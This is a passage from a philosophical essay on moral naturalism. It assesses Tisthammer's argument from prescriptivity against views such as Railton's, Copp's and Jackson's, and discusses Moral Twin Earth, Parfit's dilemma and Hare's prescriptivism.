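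On the empirical account, a property is natural if our claims about which things have it answer to evidence. More exactly, we cannot know such claims independently of all experience, unless they are true by the meanings of their words. Väyrynen gives an example that he once heard Sturgeon use in an undergraduate lecture:

1. No morally admirable person would instigate and oversee the deaths of millions of people.
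2. Hitler was a morally admirable person.
3. So Hitler did not instigate and oversee the deaths of millions of people.

Historical evidence shows that the conclusion is false, so at least one of the moral claims is false too. We can't tell from the evidence which one, but Väyrynen points out that this is normal, since scientists also test claims together with background assumptions.

The example shows that evidence can bear on moral claims, but the naturalist needs more than that. A non-naturalist can know the principle about admirable people by intuition and then use the historical record to show that Hitler was not admirable. The dispute is about how we know the principle. Religious claims can also have testable consequences when combined with other claims. "A merciful God would never allow a plague" and "God is merciful" together entail that there has never been a plague, which evidence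 refutes. Having such consequences is therefore not enough, and the naturalist has to show that evidence supports basic moral principles themselves. Whether it does is an old and unresolved question.

On the disciplinary account, a property is natural if it figures in our best scientific accounts of the world. Boyd and Sturgeon argue that ethics is an empirical discipline with as good a claim to be included as psychology or sociology. If they are right, people who work out which acts are wrong learn something about a natural property, just as psychologists do when they work out what causes anxiety.

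Most people do not think of ethics as a science, but it is hard to say why without begging the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* reports Thomas Baldwin's complaint that if natural properties are whatever the natural sciences study, it is unclear why moral philosophy isn't one of those sciences. The entry considers defining natural properties as those *fit* for scientific study, but then we need to know what makes a property fit.

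A one-term naturalist therefore has several ways to say what "natural" means without mentioning vocabulary. None of them shows that obligations are natural. Each leaves the naturalist with something substantial to prove about causes, evidence and the standing of ethics, which is a separate matter from whether moral facts can be restated in other words.

### Tisthammer's analogy with real numbers

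Tisthammer answers the argument from counting with an analogy. Nobody can write out all the digits of an irrational number, because they never end, but we can write each one. In a "theoretical or conceptual sense", if not a practical one, a decimal point and the numerals 0 to 9 are enough to describe every real number. In the same sense, Tisthammer argues, the language of physics is enough to state every physical fact, even if there are more of these facts than we have words for.

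To illustrate this, Tisthammer imagines a superhuman language that uses every real number as a letter. If facts of physics had a dozen fundamental components, such as aspects of space, matter and time, a twelve-letter word could state each fact, with one letter per component. This language would have a vast vocabulary, but its words would be about the same types of thing physicists already discuss.

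This is a good answer to the argument from counting. An unnameable length is still a length, so it belongs with the lengths we can name. The analogy works because the same ten digits make up the numbers we can write and those we can't.

That comparison does not help with moral properties, because the naturalist may deny that obligations are made up of anything that descriptive words express. The square root of minus one may be a better comparison. It has no decimal expansion, but mathematicians count it as a number. Someone could exclude it by defining "number" as "whatever has a decimal expansion", but we would learn only about the definition.

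Tisthammer adds in a note that if the natural facts and the relevant descriptive facts were each as numerous as the real numbers, one superhuman vocabulary could cover both. But having a word for every natural fact would not show that every natural fact is descriptive. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, yet not every whole number is even. The superhuman language could include a word for the fact that you ought not to set cats on fire. But if its speakers could introduce that word only by relying on "ought", the word, like "thgir", would not show that the fact is descriptive.

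### Does naturalism imply descriptivism?

Tisthammer's second argument is that naturalists ought to be moral descriptivists. It keeps premises 1 to 3 and replaces premise 4, the one about folk moral semantics. With N for "moral naturalism is true" and D for "moral descriptivism is true", the new premise is:

4\*. ∀x[NA(x) → DA(x)] → (N → D). If all natural facts are descriptive facts, then moral naturalism implies moral descriptivism.

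The earlier derivation showed that premises 1 to 3 make every natural fact descriptive. So if every moral fact is natural, every moral fact is descriptive, which makes N → D hard to deny.

The argument doesn't depend on what anyone means by "ought". If it succeeds, one-term naturalism can't do without descriptive facts. Every naturalist would have to hold that descriptive language can state what we ought to do, and would then have to either reject folk moral semantics or show that premise 4 of the first argument doesn't follow from it.

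But the argument relies on the claim that all natural facts are descriptive, which one-term naturalists deny. They can agree that it is valid, accept premise 4\* and reject the conclusion. According to the encyclopedia entry on naturalism, naturalism does not imply descriptivism, because there is no reason why facts open to empirical investigation must have descriptive names. The second argument can show naturalists who accept premises 1 to 3 what else they have to accept. To persuade a one-term naturalist, Tisthammer needs independent support for those premises, especially premise 2.

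### Scientists' words and their subject matter

According to Premise 2, descriptive language can state whatever the language of psychology and the natural sciences can state. The reply to the argument from counting changes what "can state" means in this premise. On a strict reading, the language of the sciences can state a fact if someone could state it in the kind of words scientists use. On Tisthammer's looser reading, it is enough that the fact belongs to the subject matter of those sciences.

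On the strict reading, premise 2 is plausible. "Good science doesn't moralize", as the encyclopedia entry puts it, and scientists can usually restate what they say without an "ought". But premise 1 then means that scientists' words could express every natural fact, an assumption that Sturgeon and Väyrynen question. The argument from counting applies again.

Premise 1 is much easier to accept on the looser reading, since the natural sciences aim to study the natural world. But premise 2 then becomes the claim that every fact in the *subject matter* of these sciences is descriptive. Tisthammer defends premise 2 by pointing out that scientists could restate their claims in non-normative terms. That is evidence about the claims scientists make, but not about whether the world they study also contains non-descriptive facts that they have had no occasion to state.

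To get from the one to the other, Tisthammer has to assume that the subject matter of the sciences contains no norms. Tisthammer stipulates this for psychology. For physics, it follows from taking the subject to be the constituents of the physical world and their interactions. The assumption is reasonable for physics, but the dispute between one-term naturalists and non-naturalists is over whether the facts about the natural world include obligations.

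Tisthammer could insist that the subject matter of each science is fixed by our current understanding of it and does not include obligations. But then it is less obvious that everything natural falls within the subject matter of some science. Tisthammer's list includes psychology and the natural sciences but not economics or sociology, and it would be odd to conclude that a rise in prices is not a natural fact.

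Tisthammer would presumably answer that facts about prices reduce to facts about people's minds and the things they trade, since Tisthammer describes the issue as largely one of what is "reducible to" the combined subject matter of the listed sciences. However, Sturgeon pointed out that "reduction" can mean either that moral facts are nothing but natural facts or that moral expressions have definitions in non-moral vocabulary. Cornell realists accept reduction in the first sense, since they think that more basic physical properties fully constitute every instance of goodness. If an obligation similarly consists of physical and psychological goings-on, it falls within Tisthammer's natural domain, and premise 2 is false if descriptive language cannot state the obligation. If Tisthammer means reduction by definition, obligations may fall outside the domain, but then the argument again requires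 a restatement in other words.

So the looser sense saves premise 1 but leaves premise 2 without adequate support. Tisthammer's reasons do cast some doubt on one-term naturalism, though they don't disprove it from definitions alone. Everything scientists have told us about the world so far has been descriptive, or close to it, and someone who thinks nature also contains irreducible oughts should be able to point to something those oughts explain.

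### Non-naturalism under another name

Tisthammer's other reply is that a naturalism which puts the moral ought outside the natural domain is non-naturalism under another name. The views of Chappell, a non-naturalist, give this reply some support. Chappell thinks the interesting question is whether there are irreducibly normative facts, and calls classifying them afterwards as "natural" or "non-natural" "irrelevant book-keeping". Chappell also suggests that "metaethical primitivism" would be a better name for non-naturalism. On Chappell's usage, even being commanded by God counts as a natural property, because non-normative terms could capture it.

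One-term naturalists who hold the stronger view, that only moral terms can express moral facts, agree with Chappell that a complete descriptive account of the world would leave out what we ought to do. They have therefore conceded the main point to non-naturalists who care mainly about this omission. Naturalists who hold only Dancy's weaker view have not conceded it, because they leave open whether a descriptive account could include what we ought to do.

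Being irreducible is different from being non-natural. The encyclopedia entry on non-naturalism points out that the fundamental properties of physics are natural but do not reduce to anything else. It also notes that someone could think, as Moore once did, that rightness reduces to goodness and that both are non-natural.

The two sides also disagree about more than the label. If obligations are part of the causal order and we learn about them by observation, moral inquiry should resemble medicine. Non-naturalists typically think we know basic moral truths by intuition and reflection. Someone who stopped using the words "natural" and "non-natural" would still have to decide which view is right, so the dispute is not verbal in Chalmers's sense.

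A non-naturalist might feel that even a natural ought with causes and effects of its own would lack the authority of a real ought. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) raises a similar problem for Timothy Williamson's anti-reductive realism, on which normative properties are no more exceptional than other high-level properties. Clarke-Doane agrees that such realism is "cheap", but thinks it does not give us everything realists have wanted. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. There will be some other property, which Clarke-Doane calls "ought-twin", such that we ought-twin *not* to kill the one. We could know both facts and still have to decide which to act on.

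This is a difficulty for one-term naturalists, who say that their moral properties are natural because of what they cause or how we know about them. Neither seems to settle whether we should follow the ought or its twin. But Clarke-Doane raises the problem for every view on which claims about what we ought to do state facts, including non-naturalism, so calling the property "non-natural" does not solve it either.

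## Naturalists who say one fact can be stated in both vocabularies

Two-term naturalists accept that descriptive language can express every natural fact, so they must explain how it expresses the fact that you ought not to set a cat on fire. They answer that "You ought not to set a cat on fire" states the same fact as some descriptive sentence, though the two sentences differ in sense.

*Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties* (Majors 2005) distinguishes several ways of arguing for such an identity. Some naturalists analyze moral words, and others appeal to what the identity would explain. Frank Jackson, an analytic naturalist, also argues from a principle that non-naturalists accept.

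### Two ways to state what something is

Tisthammer defines both descriptive and natural facts by whether a certain kind of language can state entirely what they are. But "stating what a fact is" could mean two things.

A chemist could describe a gravy stain on your shirt in terms of fat, starch and water. You might understand this description and still doubt that the stain is gravy, so the description differs in sense from "there is gravy on your shirt", though it seems to state the same fact.

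On the *sense reading*, a sentence states what a fact is only if it has the same sense as the original sentence. Premise 4 is then safe, because folk moral semantics implies that no descriptive phrase gives the sense of the moral "ought". But premise 1, which defines natural facts as those that the language of the sciences can state, becomes doubtful. The chemist's description does not have the sense of "there is gravy on your shirt", so unless "gravy" belongs to the language of chemistry, the presence of the gravy is not a natural fact. If wrongness is non-natural only in this way, naturalists can accept that.

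Tisthammer could answer that "gravy" does belong to that language, which can take in new words for the kinds of thing chemists study. This is sensible, but it makes the test depend on what a word refers to and not on how the word presents it. If "wrong" refers to a property that psychologists study, "wrong" passes the test too.

On the *fact reading*, a sentence only has to state the same fact, however it presents that fact. Two-term naturalists can then accept premises 1, 2 and 3 but doubt premise 4, because a claim about the sense of "ought" does not establish which fact an "ought" sentence states.

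| | Sense reading | Fact reading |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: the language of the sciences can state every natural fact | Doubtful, because it excludes facts that are plainly natural | Two-term naturalists accept it |
| Premise 2: descriptive language can state whatever that language can | Plausible | Two-term naturalists accept it |
| Premise 4: on the folk meaning of "ought", no fact about obligation is descriptive | Follows from the folk meaning | Doubtful, because sense does not settle which fact it is |

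Every premise is plausible if we read premises 1 to 3 in terms of facts and premise 4 in terms of sense, but then "descriptive fact" changes its meaning between premises and the conclusion does not follow. Chemists can state the fact about your shirt in a description that does not have the sense of "gravy". Similarly, a description could state the fact that an act is wrong without having the sense of "wrong".

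Removing this obstacle does not show that moral facts are natural, because two-term naturalists still have to say which descriptive facts are the moral ones and how such facts could guide anybody.

### Railton on a person's good

In *Naturalism and Prescriptivity*, Peter Railton (1989) takes up both tasks for a related subject, a person's good. This means what is good *for* someone, which is not yet a moral matter. Claims about a person's good have a descriptive side, because we believe them, reason with them, support them with evidence and use them in explanations. For example, we might say that someone has had fewer wild swings of enthusiasm and disappointment since gaining a clearer idea of what is good for him. Such claims also have a prescriptive side, because they guide what people do.

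Railton looks for a natural property that could account for both sides, and offers a *reforming definition*. Such a definition keeps most of what people use a word for and revises the rest. His example is hedonism, the theory that a person's good is happiness, although he finds a different theory more plausible. *Metaethics 0009* (2019), a blog post on the paper, sets out five things that a naturalist has to do:

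1. Find a natural property that talk about a person's good could be about.
2. Give evidence that the property exists and explains things we observe.
3. Explain how this property, given its character, could come to guide people in the way that the idea of their good does, and not by accident.
4. Show that the definition departs from the ordinary idea by a tolerable amount.
5. Show that people who learned of the identity would not stop being guided by claims about their good.

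The fourth requirement allows some revision. People once thought water was an element, and had to give this up when they learned that it is H2O. But nobody could define "good" as "cholesterol-laden", because the definition would abandon nearly everything we use the word for.

Another case in Railton's notes suggests how an identity might fail the fifth requirement. A freighter's record of bizarre collisions led people to think it was jinxed, until someone found an accidental cross-connection in its steering. The fault explains the collisions, but anyone who learns of it will stop talking about jinxes and get the steering repaired.

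Happiness better meets the requirement about guidance. Railton thinks it is psychologically impossible, and perhaps impossible in a stronger sense, to experience happiness without being drawn to it. If so, the fact that a change of job would make you happier can guide you without a non-natural property. It can do so because of what happiness and human beings are like, not because of the meaning of the sentence that states it.

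This sort of guidance depends on people's interests. Railton says that if there were commands of reason, some prescriptions might have force for people regardless of their interests, but his paper starts from a sense that no such theory will work. So the ought he explains is closer to Tisthammer's hypothetical ought than to a prescriptive one.

Tisthammer cites Railton's paper as an example of revisionism, and allows that a revised meaning might well make moral facts natural. Railton anticipated the complaint and imagines a critic who says that ordinary talk about a person's good presupposes "rational command", so a hedonist who drops this idea has changed the subject. The hedonist replies that the idea may belong to philosophers and not to ordinary speakers. If the idea implies that nothing is good in itself, it needs much stronger support before we accept it.

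This reply is persuasive about a person's good, since what is good for you plausibly depends partly on what you can care about. It is less persuasive about obligation, since most of us would say that the torturer ought to stop even if stopping would not benefit him.

Railton also disagrees with Tisthammer about method. Railton treats naturalism as a policy of inquiry, modelled on how people have arrived at successful theories, and thinks inquiry has to find out which properties are natural. Someone with this view has no reason to accept a definition of "natural" that fixes in advance which words can express a natural fact.

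Railton's preferred theory identifies your good with what an idealised version of you, with full information, would want you to want. Suppose Sam wants to train as a surgeon, not knowing that he would come to dread every operation. A fully informed Sam would want the actual Sam to want something else. A review of Railton's collection *Facts, Values, and Norms* explains that facts about the actual person's dispositions make such claims true. The claims therefore state natural facts, even though the idealised Sam does not exist.

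Railton builds on this theory to explain wrongness as a failure to promote everyone's interests impartially. The connection with guidance is weaker here because, although an idealised Sam cares about Sam, the interests that settle what is wrong belong mostly to other people, and the torturer may not care about them at all. Tisthammer's argument challenges this part of Railton's theory, since it concerns only obligation.

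### Copp on wrongness

David Copp's theory makes a prohibition part of what wrongness is. According to a review of his *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp proposes roughly that an act is wrong if it is prohibited by the system of standards that would do the most to enable the society to meet its needs, if it had currency there.

A fishing village might meet its needs best if everyone accepted a code that includes the rule "do not keep undersized fish". On Copp's theory, it would then be wrong to keep undersized fish there, even if the villagers had never adopted the code. Economists and psychologists could investigate which code would serve the village best, so the wrongness would be a natural fact. Calling the act wrong both describes it and relates it to a standard that forbids it. Copp thinks this relation gives moral claims a kind of normativity that "fermentation produces alcohol" lacks.

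Tisthammer would probably count Copp's fact as descriptive. "The best code for this village forbids keeping undersized fish" reports a prohibition, much as a claim about someone's moral beliefs reports those beliefs. A villager could agree that the best code forbids this and still wonder whether to throw an undersized fish back.

Copp can answer that the code, unlike the rules of chess, is not arbitrary. A society needs its members to get along and cooperate, so it would be rational for the society to choose the code that best allows this. This gives the village a good reason to want the code, but it does not follow that each villager has a reason to obey it, especially one who could keep the fish unnoticed. Copp explains better than most naturalists how a natural fact could *forbid* something, but it is still open whether the prohibition has authority over someone who would gain by ignoring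 it.

### Jackson's argument from supervenience

Railton and Copp each propose a particular property, whereas Jackson argues in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) that every moral property is descriptive, whichever moral theory is true. His argument relies on supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some descriptive respect. If one lie is wrong and another is not, something else must differ, such as who was hurt or what the liar knew. Majors knows of nobody, naturalist or not, who denies this principle.

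Jackson says that if two possible worlds, or complete ways that things could be, are exactly alike descriptively, they are exactly alike ethically. He thinks this holds without exception, unlike the corresponding claim that worlds exactly alike physically are exactly alike mentally. Two worlds could be physically alike but differ mentally because one also contained a ghost with thoughts of its own.

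To see how the argument works, suppose Ana is a lifeguard and there are only three ways the world could be.

| What is happening | The right act for Ana |
|---|---|
| A swimmer is drowning in a calm sea | Swimming out |
| A swimmer is drowning in a sea too rough to swim in | Calling the lifeboat |
| A swimmer is waving to a friend | Staying at her post |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take a moral sentence, such as "Ana ought to help the swimmer". It is true in the world with the calm sea and the world with the rough sea, and false in the world where the swimmer is waving.
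2. Describe, without moral words, each world in which the sentence is true.
3. Join the descriptions with "or": "A swimmer is drowning in a calm sea, or a swimmer is drowning in a sea too rough to swim in."
4. If the moral sentence is true, the descriptive one is too, because we listed every world in which the moral sentence is true.
5. If the descriptive sentence is true, the moral one is too. By supervenience, no world could fit one of the full descriptions and differ morally from the world we described.
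6. So the two sentences are true in exactly the same possible worlds.

We can do the same for "right". An act of Ana's is right if and only if it is swimming out to someone drowning in a calm sea, or calling the lifeboat for someone drowning in a rough one, or staying at her post while a swimmer waves. If the list covered all possible worlds, it might be infinitely long, but it would contain no moral words.

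Jackson's last step is the claim that if two predicates apply to the same things in every possible case, they pick out the same property. It follows that rightness is the property that the long descriptive predicate picks out. This conclusion is about descriptive properties, which may include supernatural ones, since a description of a world might mention gods. It still contradicts premise 4 on the fact reading, because it implies that facts about obligation are descriptive.

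Tisthammer concedes most of what Jackson needs by allowing that there may be some descriptive quality Q such that, in every possible case, an act is obligatory if and only if it has Q. If Jackson's last step is correct, being obligatory and having Q are the same property, whatever "ought" means.

Allan Gibbard reaches a similar result from a theory on which normative concepts are prescriptive in a strong sense. As Majors reports, Gibbard thinks they concern what to do and not merely how things are. He imagines someone who has a plan for every possible situation and who picks out the act to do in each by some natural feature. The whole plan then amounts to doing whatever has one long disjunctive property, which Gibbard identifies with the property of being the thing to do. He concludes that non-naturalists like Moore were right about moral *concepts* but wrong to think that there are non-natural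 *properties*, since a prescriptive concept can refer to a natural property.

### Whether properties that always go together are identical

Many philosophers reject Jackson's last step. Every possible triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and vice versa. But a side is not an angle, so having equal sides seems to be a different property from having equal angles.

Jackson replies that there is one property here, which we conceive of in two ways. Majors thinks this comes close to begging the question, because the difference between sides and angles appears to be a difference in the triangle. Majors adds that Jackson's principle leaves only one property that everything has necessarily, so being identical to itself and being such that seven is prime would be the same property.

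The triangle example shows that Jackson's principle is not obvious, and Jackson needs more than the principle to refute a non-naturalist. But a proof in geometry explains why equal sides and equal angles always go together. If rightness is distinct from every descriptive property, it is natural to ask why it always goes together with one of them. Jackson can simply answer that there is only one property. Non-naturalists can say that basic moral principles are necessary truths, but they then have to accept these connections without a comparable proof.

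Jackson also calls non-descriptive moral properties "ethical idlers". Suppose we know that an action would kill many people and save nobody. We would not take seriously someone who insisted on checking for a further, non-descriptive property before deciding whether the action was permissible. Majors answers that there is nothing to check because, on any plausible moral theory, the descriptive features already guarantee that the act is impermissible. The example shows only that moral properties supervene on descriptive ones, which nobody disputes. Majors's reply is correct, but it implies that the extra property matters little in deciding how to act.

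Majors's main objection is that the long disjunction may not pick out a natural property, even though each item on the list is natural. Majors proposes that a property belongs to a certain kind only if we can pick it out with the descriptive and explanatory resources of that kind. Physicists can pick out electrons by their charge, but nobody could compile the list of right acts without already knowing which acts are right.

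One could reply that a list's meaning need not include what we must know to write it. You need to know the results of a lottery to write down the winning numbers, but the list contains only numbers. Someone with no moral concepts could take Ana's list and sort her acts correctly. In this respect the disjunction is better than Eklund's alien word "thgir", which has no meaning apart from our word "right".

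Majors has a second version of the requirement that avoids this reply. On this version, things that share a natural property must have something in common that can be described in natural terms. All electrons, for example, have the same charge. Swimming out, calling the lifeboat and staying put seem to have nothing in common apart from being right. *Naturalism and Normativity* quotes a similar complaint from John McDowell, who doubted that the terms we use to describe the items on such a list would always let us say what groups them together.

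Whether Jackson's property is natural depends on which moral theory is true. If utilitarianism is correct, Ana's three acts have something natural in common, since each produces the most happiness available, and a naturalist can name this property without listing cases. If right acts share nothing that descriptive terms could capture, Jackson's property is only a collection of cases. Majors's requirement is then a good reason to deny that it is a natural property, at least for those who think that natural properties must figure in explanations. So supervenience alone does not establish two-term naturalism. The argument also needs a moral theory that finds a pattern in the right acts. Bart Streumer, who also thinks that necessarily coextensive predicates ascribe one property, uses this principle to argue that there are no normative properties.

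### Letting the role settle the reference

Another way to resist premise 4 is to adopt Jackson's view that "right" refers to whatever property plays the rightness role in folk morality. Elliott and Isserow explain that if nothing plays the role perfectly, the word refers to whatever comes closest, provided it comes close enough. Our moral words can therefore still refer to something even if folk morality contains mistakes.

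Suppose part of the folk role for "ought" is that no descriptive account of obligation is complete, as Tisthammer believes. An analytic naturalist can treat this as one requirement among many. Obligations also have to bear on people's well-being, weigh heavily in deciding what to do, and justify blame when people ignore them. A descriptive property that met all the other requirements could be what "ought" refers to, and folk morality would then be mistaken about its nature. People made a similar mistake when they thought water was an element.

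To block this reply, a non-naturalist has to show that prescriptivity is indispensable, so that nothing descriptive could come close enough. The case for this is stronger than for most parts of the role, because Tisthammer treats prescriptivity as a *defining* characteristic of the moral ought. But its indispensability is a further claim about how people use the word "ought", and showing that they normally think of oughts as prescriptive does not establish it.

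### Moral Twin Earth

If descriptive properties fix what moral words refer to, a community whose moral words track different properties will mean something different by them. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons use this consequence against naturalism in their Moral Twin Earth thought experiment.

They model it on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Many philosophers judge that XYZ is not water, and that "water" on Twin Earth means something different from our word. So when we say that water is H2O and a Twin Earth chemist says "water is not H2O", we and the chemist do not disagree.

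People on Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "good" much as we do. They apply the words to actions and institutions, care about people's well-being, and usually act on their moral judgements. But different natural properties regulate their use of the words. We might suppose that our moral views are roughly consequentialist, so that we judge acts by their results, while theirs put more weight on duties.

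Suppose we say that an act is right and the other community says it is not. If moral words, like "water", got their meaning from the natural properties that regulate their use, we would mean different things by "right" and would not be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons think it is far more natural to say that we disagree about what is right, and they conclude that moral words do not get their meaning this way. A non-naturalist can explain the disagreement by saying that both communities use a prescriptive "ought" and differ about what they ought to do.

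In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Dowell (2014) accepts that people have this intuition but denies that it is evidence about meaning. We answer Putnam's question of whether XYZ is water by using our own word, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask us to compare our word with one in an imaginary foreign language. Being able to use "elm" in conversation does not enable an English speaker to tell which words in every possible language would mean the same, and Dowell sees no reason to expect more from people who can use "right".

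Facts about language learning support this. By the end of high school the average child has learned about sixty thousand words, many of them from a single encounter, and blind children learn words as fast as sighted ones. Children also learn moral words early, which they could hardly do if using "wrong" competently required the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language.

Dowell's argument is strong against anyone who treats the intuition as direct evidence about meaning. It does less to dispel the impression that the two communities disagree, and a theory might have to explain that impression even if ordinary speakers are not experts on translation.

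Elliott and Isserow accept that sense and try to explain it. They argue that people can really disagree even when they mean different things by their words. In one of their cases, Kano, a visitor from another world, seems to tell Sonya that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun. She later learns that his word "conscious" means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other but still disagree, because Kano thinks it is permissible to torture any being that can speak, and Sonya thinks it is never permissible to torture a conscious being for fun.

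They apply this to Moral Twin Earth. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory and Kano says that it is not, and each sentence is true given what its speaker means by "obligatory". But Sonya also believes that, all things considered, people typically ought to give unless they have strong self-interested reasons not to, and Kano rejects this. Both connect what they call "obligatory" with weighty reasons, so applying the word differently leads them to conflicting beliefs about what people have most reason to do.

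The explanation relies on a shared all-things-considered "ought", which is also normative. If analytic naturalists leave this "ought" unanalysed, a non-naturalist can apply the argument from prescriptivity to it. If they analyse it by its role in a broader folk theory, critics can imagine a world whose people differ from us about that role as well. Elliott and Isserow reply that if two theories connect their normative words to the rest of the world in similar ways but apply them to different acts, they will probably make conflicting claims about the non-normative world.

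This is plausible for most imaginable communities. But suppose we and the twins agree on every non-normative fact, including how each of us will feel and behave, and we tell people to give while they tell people not to. We still seem to disagree about what to do. Analytic naturalists can call this a clash of attitudes, as some philosophers do for the original case, but they would then concede that part of a moral dispute is not about any fact that the parties state.

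### Chappell's two-dimensional argument

Chappell's 2016 blog post *The 2-D Argument Against Metaethical Naturalism* gives a related argument that does not rely on other communities. The claim is that moral words lack the feature that made it possible to discover what water is.

There are two ways to ask what a word applies to in another possible world. Consider a world whose lakes contain XYZ. If we suppose that our actual world has turned out to be like this, "water" applies to XYZ. If we hold fixed that our own lakes contain H2O and treat the other world as a way things might have been, "water" applies only to H2O, so the lakes there contain no water. In two-dimensional semantics, the first pattern is the word's *primary intension* and the second is its *secondary intension*. "Water" and "H2O" have the same secondary intension but different primary intensions, which explains why it was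 a discovery that water is H2O.

Chappell claims that moral words refer to the same things whether we suppose a case is actual or treat it as merely possible. Imagine a society that approves of sadistic cruelty to animals. Such cruelty is wrong there whether we suppose that our own society is like this or treat the case as a mere possibility. So if "good" refers to happiness, it does so in both cases. But words that share a primary intension, meaning that they refer to the same things in any case we suppose to be actual, seem to mean much the same. "Water" and "the watery stuff around here" are an example, though they can refer to different things in a merely possible case. "Good" would then mean much the same as "happiness", and it plainly doesn't.

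Non-naturalists avoid this problem because they think "good" refers to a property of its own whichever way we ask the question. To find out which things have it, we need moral insight as well as an understanding of the word.

A commenter on the post objected that mathematical phrases can apply to the same thing in every world, on either way of asking, and still differ in meaning. Chappell answered that such phrases pick out different mathematical properties that turn out to belong to the same number, and doubted that a naturalist could rely on mathematics alone. The same commenter compared "wrong" with "red", whose full analysis might be too complicated for anyone to have found yet. Chappell replied that we can already outline an account of colour that seems to leave nothing out, whereas proposals such as "whatever we approve of" do not even seem like the beginning of an account of goodness.

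The argument is a difficulty for naturalists who rely on the comparison with water. They have to show that moral words have a gap between the two patterns, or find another explanation of how one property can have two such different names. The argument has less force against Jackson, whose descriptive analysis of "right" is too complicated to be obvious. Against him, it rests on the intuition that Enoch and Dancy start from, that every descriptive account leaves something out.

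### What the word "ought" would be for

If descriptive language can state every moral fact, we may wonder why we need moral language. Parfit turned this question into a dilemma. As Laskowski explains, Parfit divided naturalists who do not rely on definitions into two camps. *Hard naturalists* say we could replace our normative beliefs with beliefs about natural facts and lose nothing. *Soft naturalists*, among whom Parfit counted Railton and Stephen Darwall, say we still need to make normative claims.

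Parfit thought that hard naturalism was false and soft naturalism incoherent. He argued that if we need normative claims, it must be because they state important facts that we could not state in any other way. Those facts would then be irreducibly normative, and naturalists deny that there are any such facts.

Laskowski replies that Parfit assumes we think normative thoughts *only* to think about normative properties, when they might have another use as well. Jon Tresan, for example, suggests that a normative thought is an ordinary natural thought accompanied by a desire. To think that stealing is wrong might be to think that stealing fails to maximise happiness while wanting to avoid whatever fails to maximise it. The thought is about a natural property, but it also helps us decide whether to steal. A naturalist can therefore say that we need normative thoughts even though they reveal no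 extra facts.

This answers the charge of incoherence, but it makes normative thought partly a matter of desire. Parfit assumed that his opponents took normative claims to state facts, and Laskowski allows that the objection may still succeed against naturalists who think normative thoughts are only beliefs. They could point to other cases where one fact can be presented in two ways. At noon, "the train leaves at noon" and "the train leaves now" seem to report the same departure, but only the second will make you run. "Ought" might likewise present a natural fact in a way that bears directly on what to do. The comparison explains how a presentation can make a practical difference, but you run only because you already want to catch the train.

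Parfit may have ended up close to this position. He and Railton discussed their differences in a later volume of *On What Matters*, and Bedke reads Parfit as willing to grant that normative properties, in a robust metaphysical sense, can be identical with certain natural ones. Parfit still insisted that normative and natural concepts differ. Laskowski, in *Resisting Reductive Realism*, similarly holds that the objections to reducing normativity fail, and that we can learn about our concepts of goodness and reasons from how they fail.

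Bedke thinks that even this much should trouble naturalists. A community without concepts such as "should", "is a reason to" and "justifies" would seem seriously handicapped in what its members could think and tell each other. Yet if naturalism is true, they could in principle think about every property that we can. Naturalists who follow Tresan can say that such people would lack a link between their beliefs and their motives. But people with no concept of justification could still want things and act on their beliefs about how to get them. They could not ask whether they were right to want those things, and adding a desire to a natural belief would not obviously enable them to ask.

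## Views that accept the prescriptive premise and deny moral facts

People who ask whether they were right to want something seem to be asking for more than a description of what they want. Non-naturalists infer that there is a further, non-natural fact to find out. But the answer might be a decision rather than a fact, or the question might be about a kind of fact that doesn't exist. Philosophers have reached each of these conclusions from a premise very close to Tisthammer's.

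### Hare on commending and commanding

R. M. Hare is the best-known philosopher to hold this kind of view. *The Language of Morals* (1952) sets out his theory, prescriptivism, which holds that moral words serve mainly to guide choices, not to state facts.

Suppose we define a good strawberry as one that is sweet, juicy and red. A greengrocer who tells a shopper that sweet, juicy, red strawberries are good means to recommend them. On the definition, however, the greengrocer has only said that strawberries with those qualities have those qualities, which recommends nothing. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, sets out Hare's reasoning in steps like these, where C is any descriptive quality:

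1. If "a good strawberry" means "a strawberry that is C", then "strawberries that are C are good" means "strawberries that are C are C".
2. Nobody can commend strawberries by saying that those that are C are C.
3. People do commend strawberries by saying that those that are C are good.
4. So "a good strawberry" does not mean "a strawberry that is C".

Hare saw this as a restatement of Moore's argument. It improves on Moore's version by explaining that the question feels open because commending something is a different activity from defining a word. But the argument assumes that commending something is more than stating a fact about it, and Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that naturalists deny this.

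Facts often influence choices. Hare pointed out that if you want a man to take off his trousers, telling him that a scorpion has just crawled up the leg works better than ordering him to. But Hare thought that moral claims guide action in a stricter sense. A guest who dislikes the sea can accept that a hotel faces the sea and still not book a room. In Hare's view, nobody can sincerely accept "I ought to book this room", in the full sense of "ought", without being ready to book it.

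Hare explains this by claiming that "ought" entails a command, so that "You ought to visit your mother" entails "Visit your mother". He adds a rule of logic that a command follows only from premises that include a command. If moral claims entail commands and purely descriptive claims do not, moral claims are not purely descriptive. Hare thus reaches the first step of the argument from prescriptivity by a different route.

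The weak point is the claim that only commands can guide action in the strict sense. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no argument for it in *The Language of Morals* and suggests an alternative. "You ought to visit your mother" might mean something like "You have a stronger reason to visit her than not to". If having a reason involves wanting something, and wanting something involves being disposed to act, then anyone who correctly accepts this statement is already disposed to go. A statement of fact would then guide action as strictly as Hare requires. This alternative doesn't help with a torturer who wants to carry on, but it shows that a close connection between judging and acting doesn't require commands.

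### The missionary and the islanders

Hare imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. By coincidence, the islanders' most general word of praise is "good", as in English. The islanders apply it to bold people who collect many scalps, and the missionary applies it to gentle people who collect none. Each side finds the other's judgements astonishing, but they understand each other, because both know that "good" is the word for commending people. If the word had only a descriptive meaning, it would mean something like "gentle" in English and "rich in scalps" on the island, and the two sides would not disagree. Horgan and Timmons used the same idea almost forty years later in their Moral Twin Earth thought experiment.

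Hare concludes that "good" has a prescriptive meaning, which stays the same when people's standards change, and a descriptive meaning, which changes with them. In a village where everyone admires thrift, someone who hears "She is a good woman" may learn that she is careful with money.

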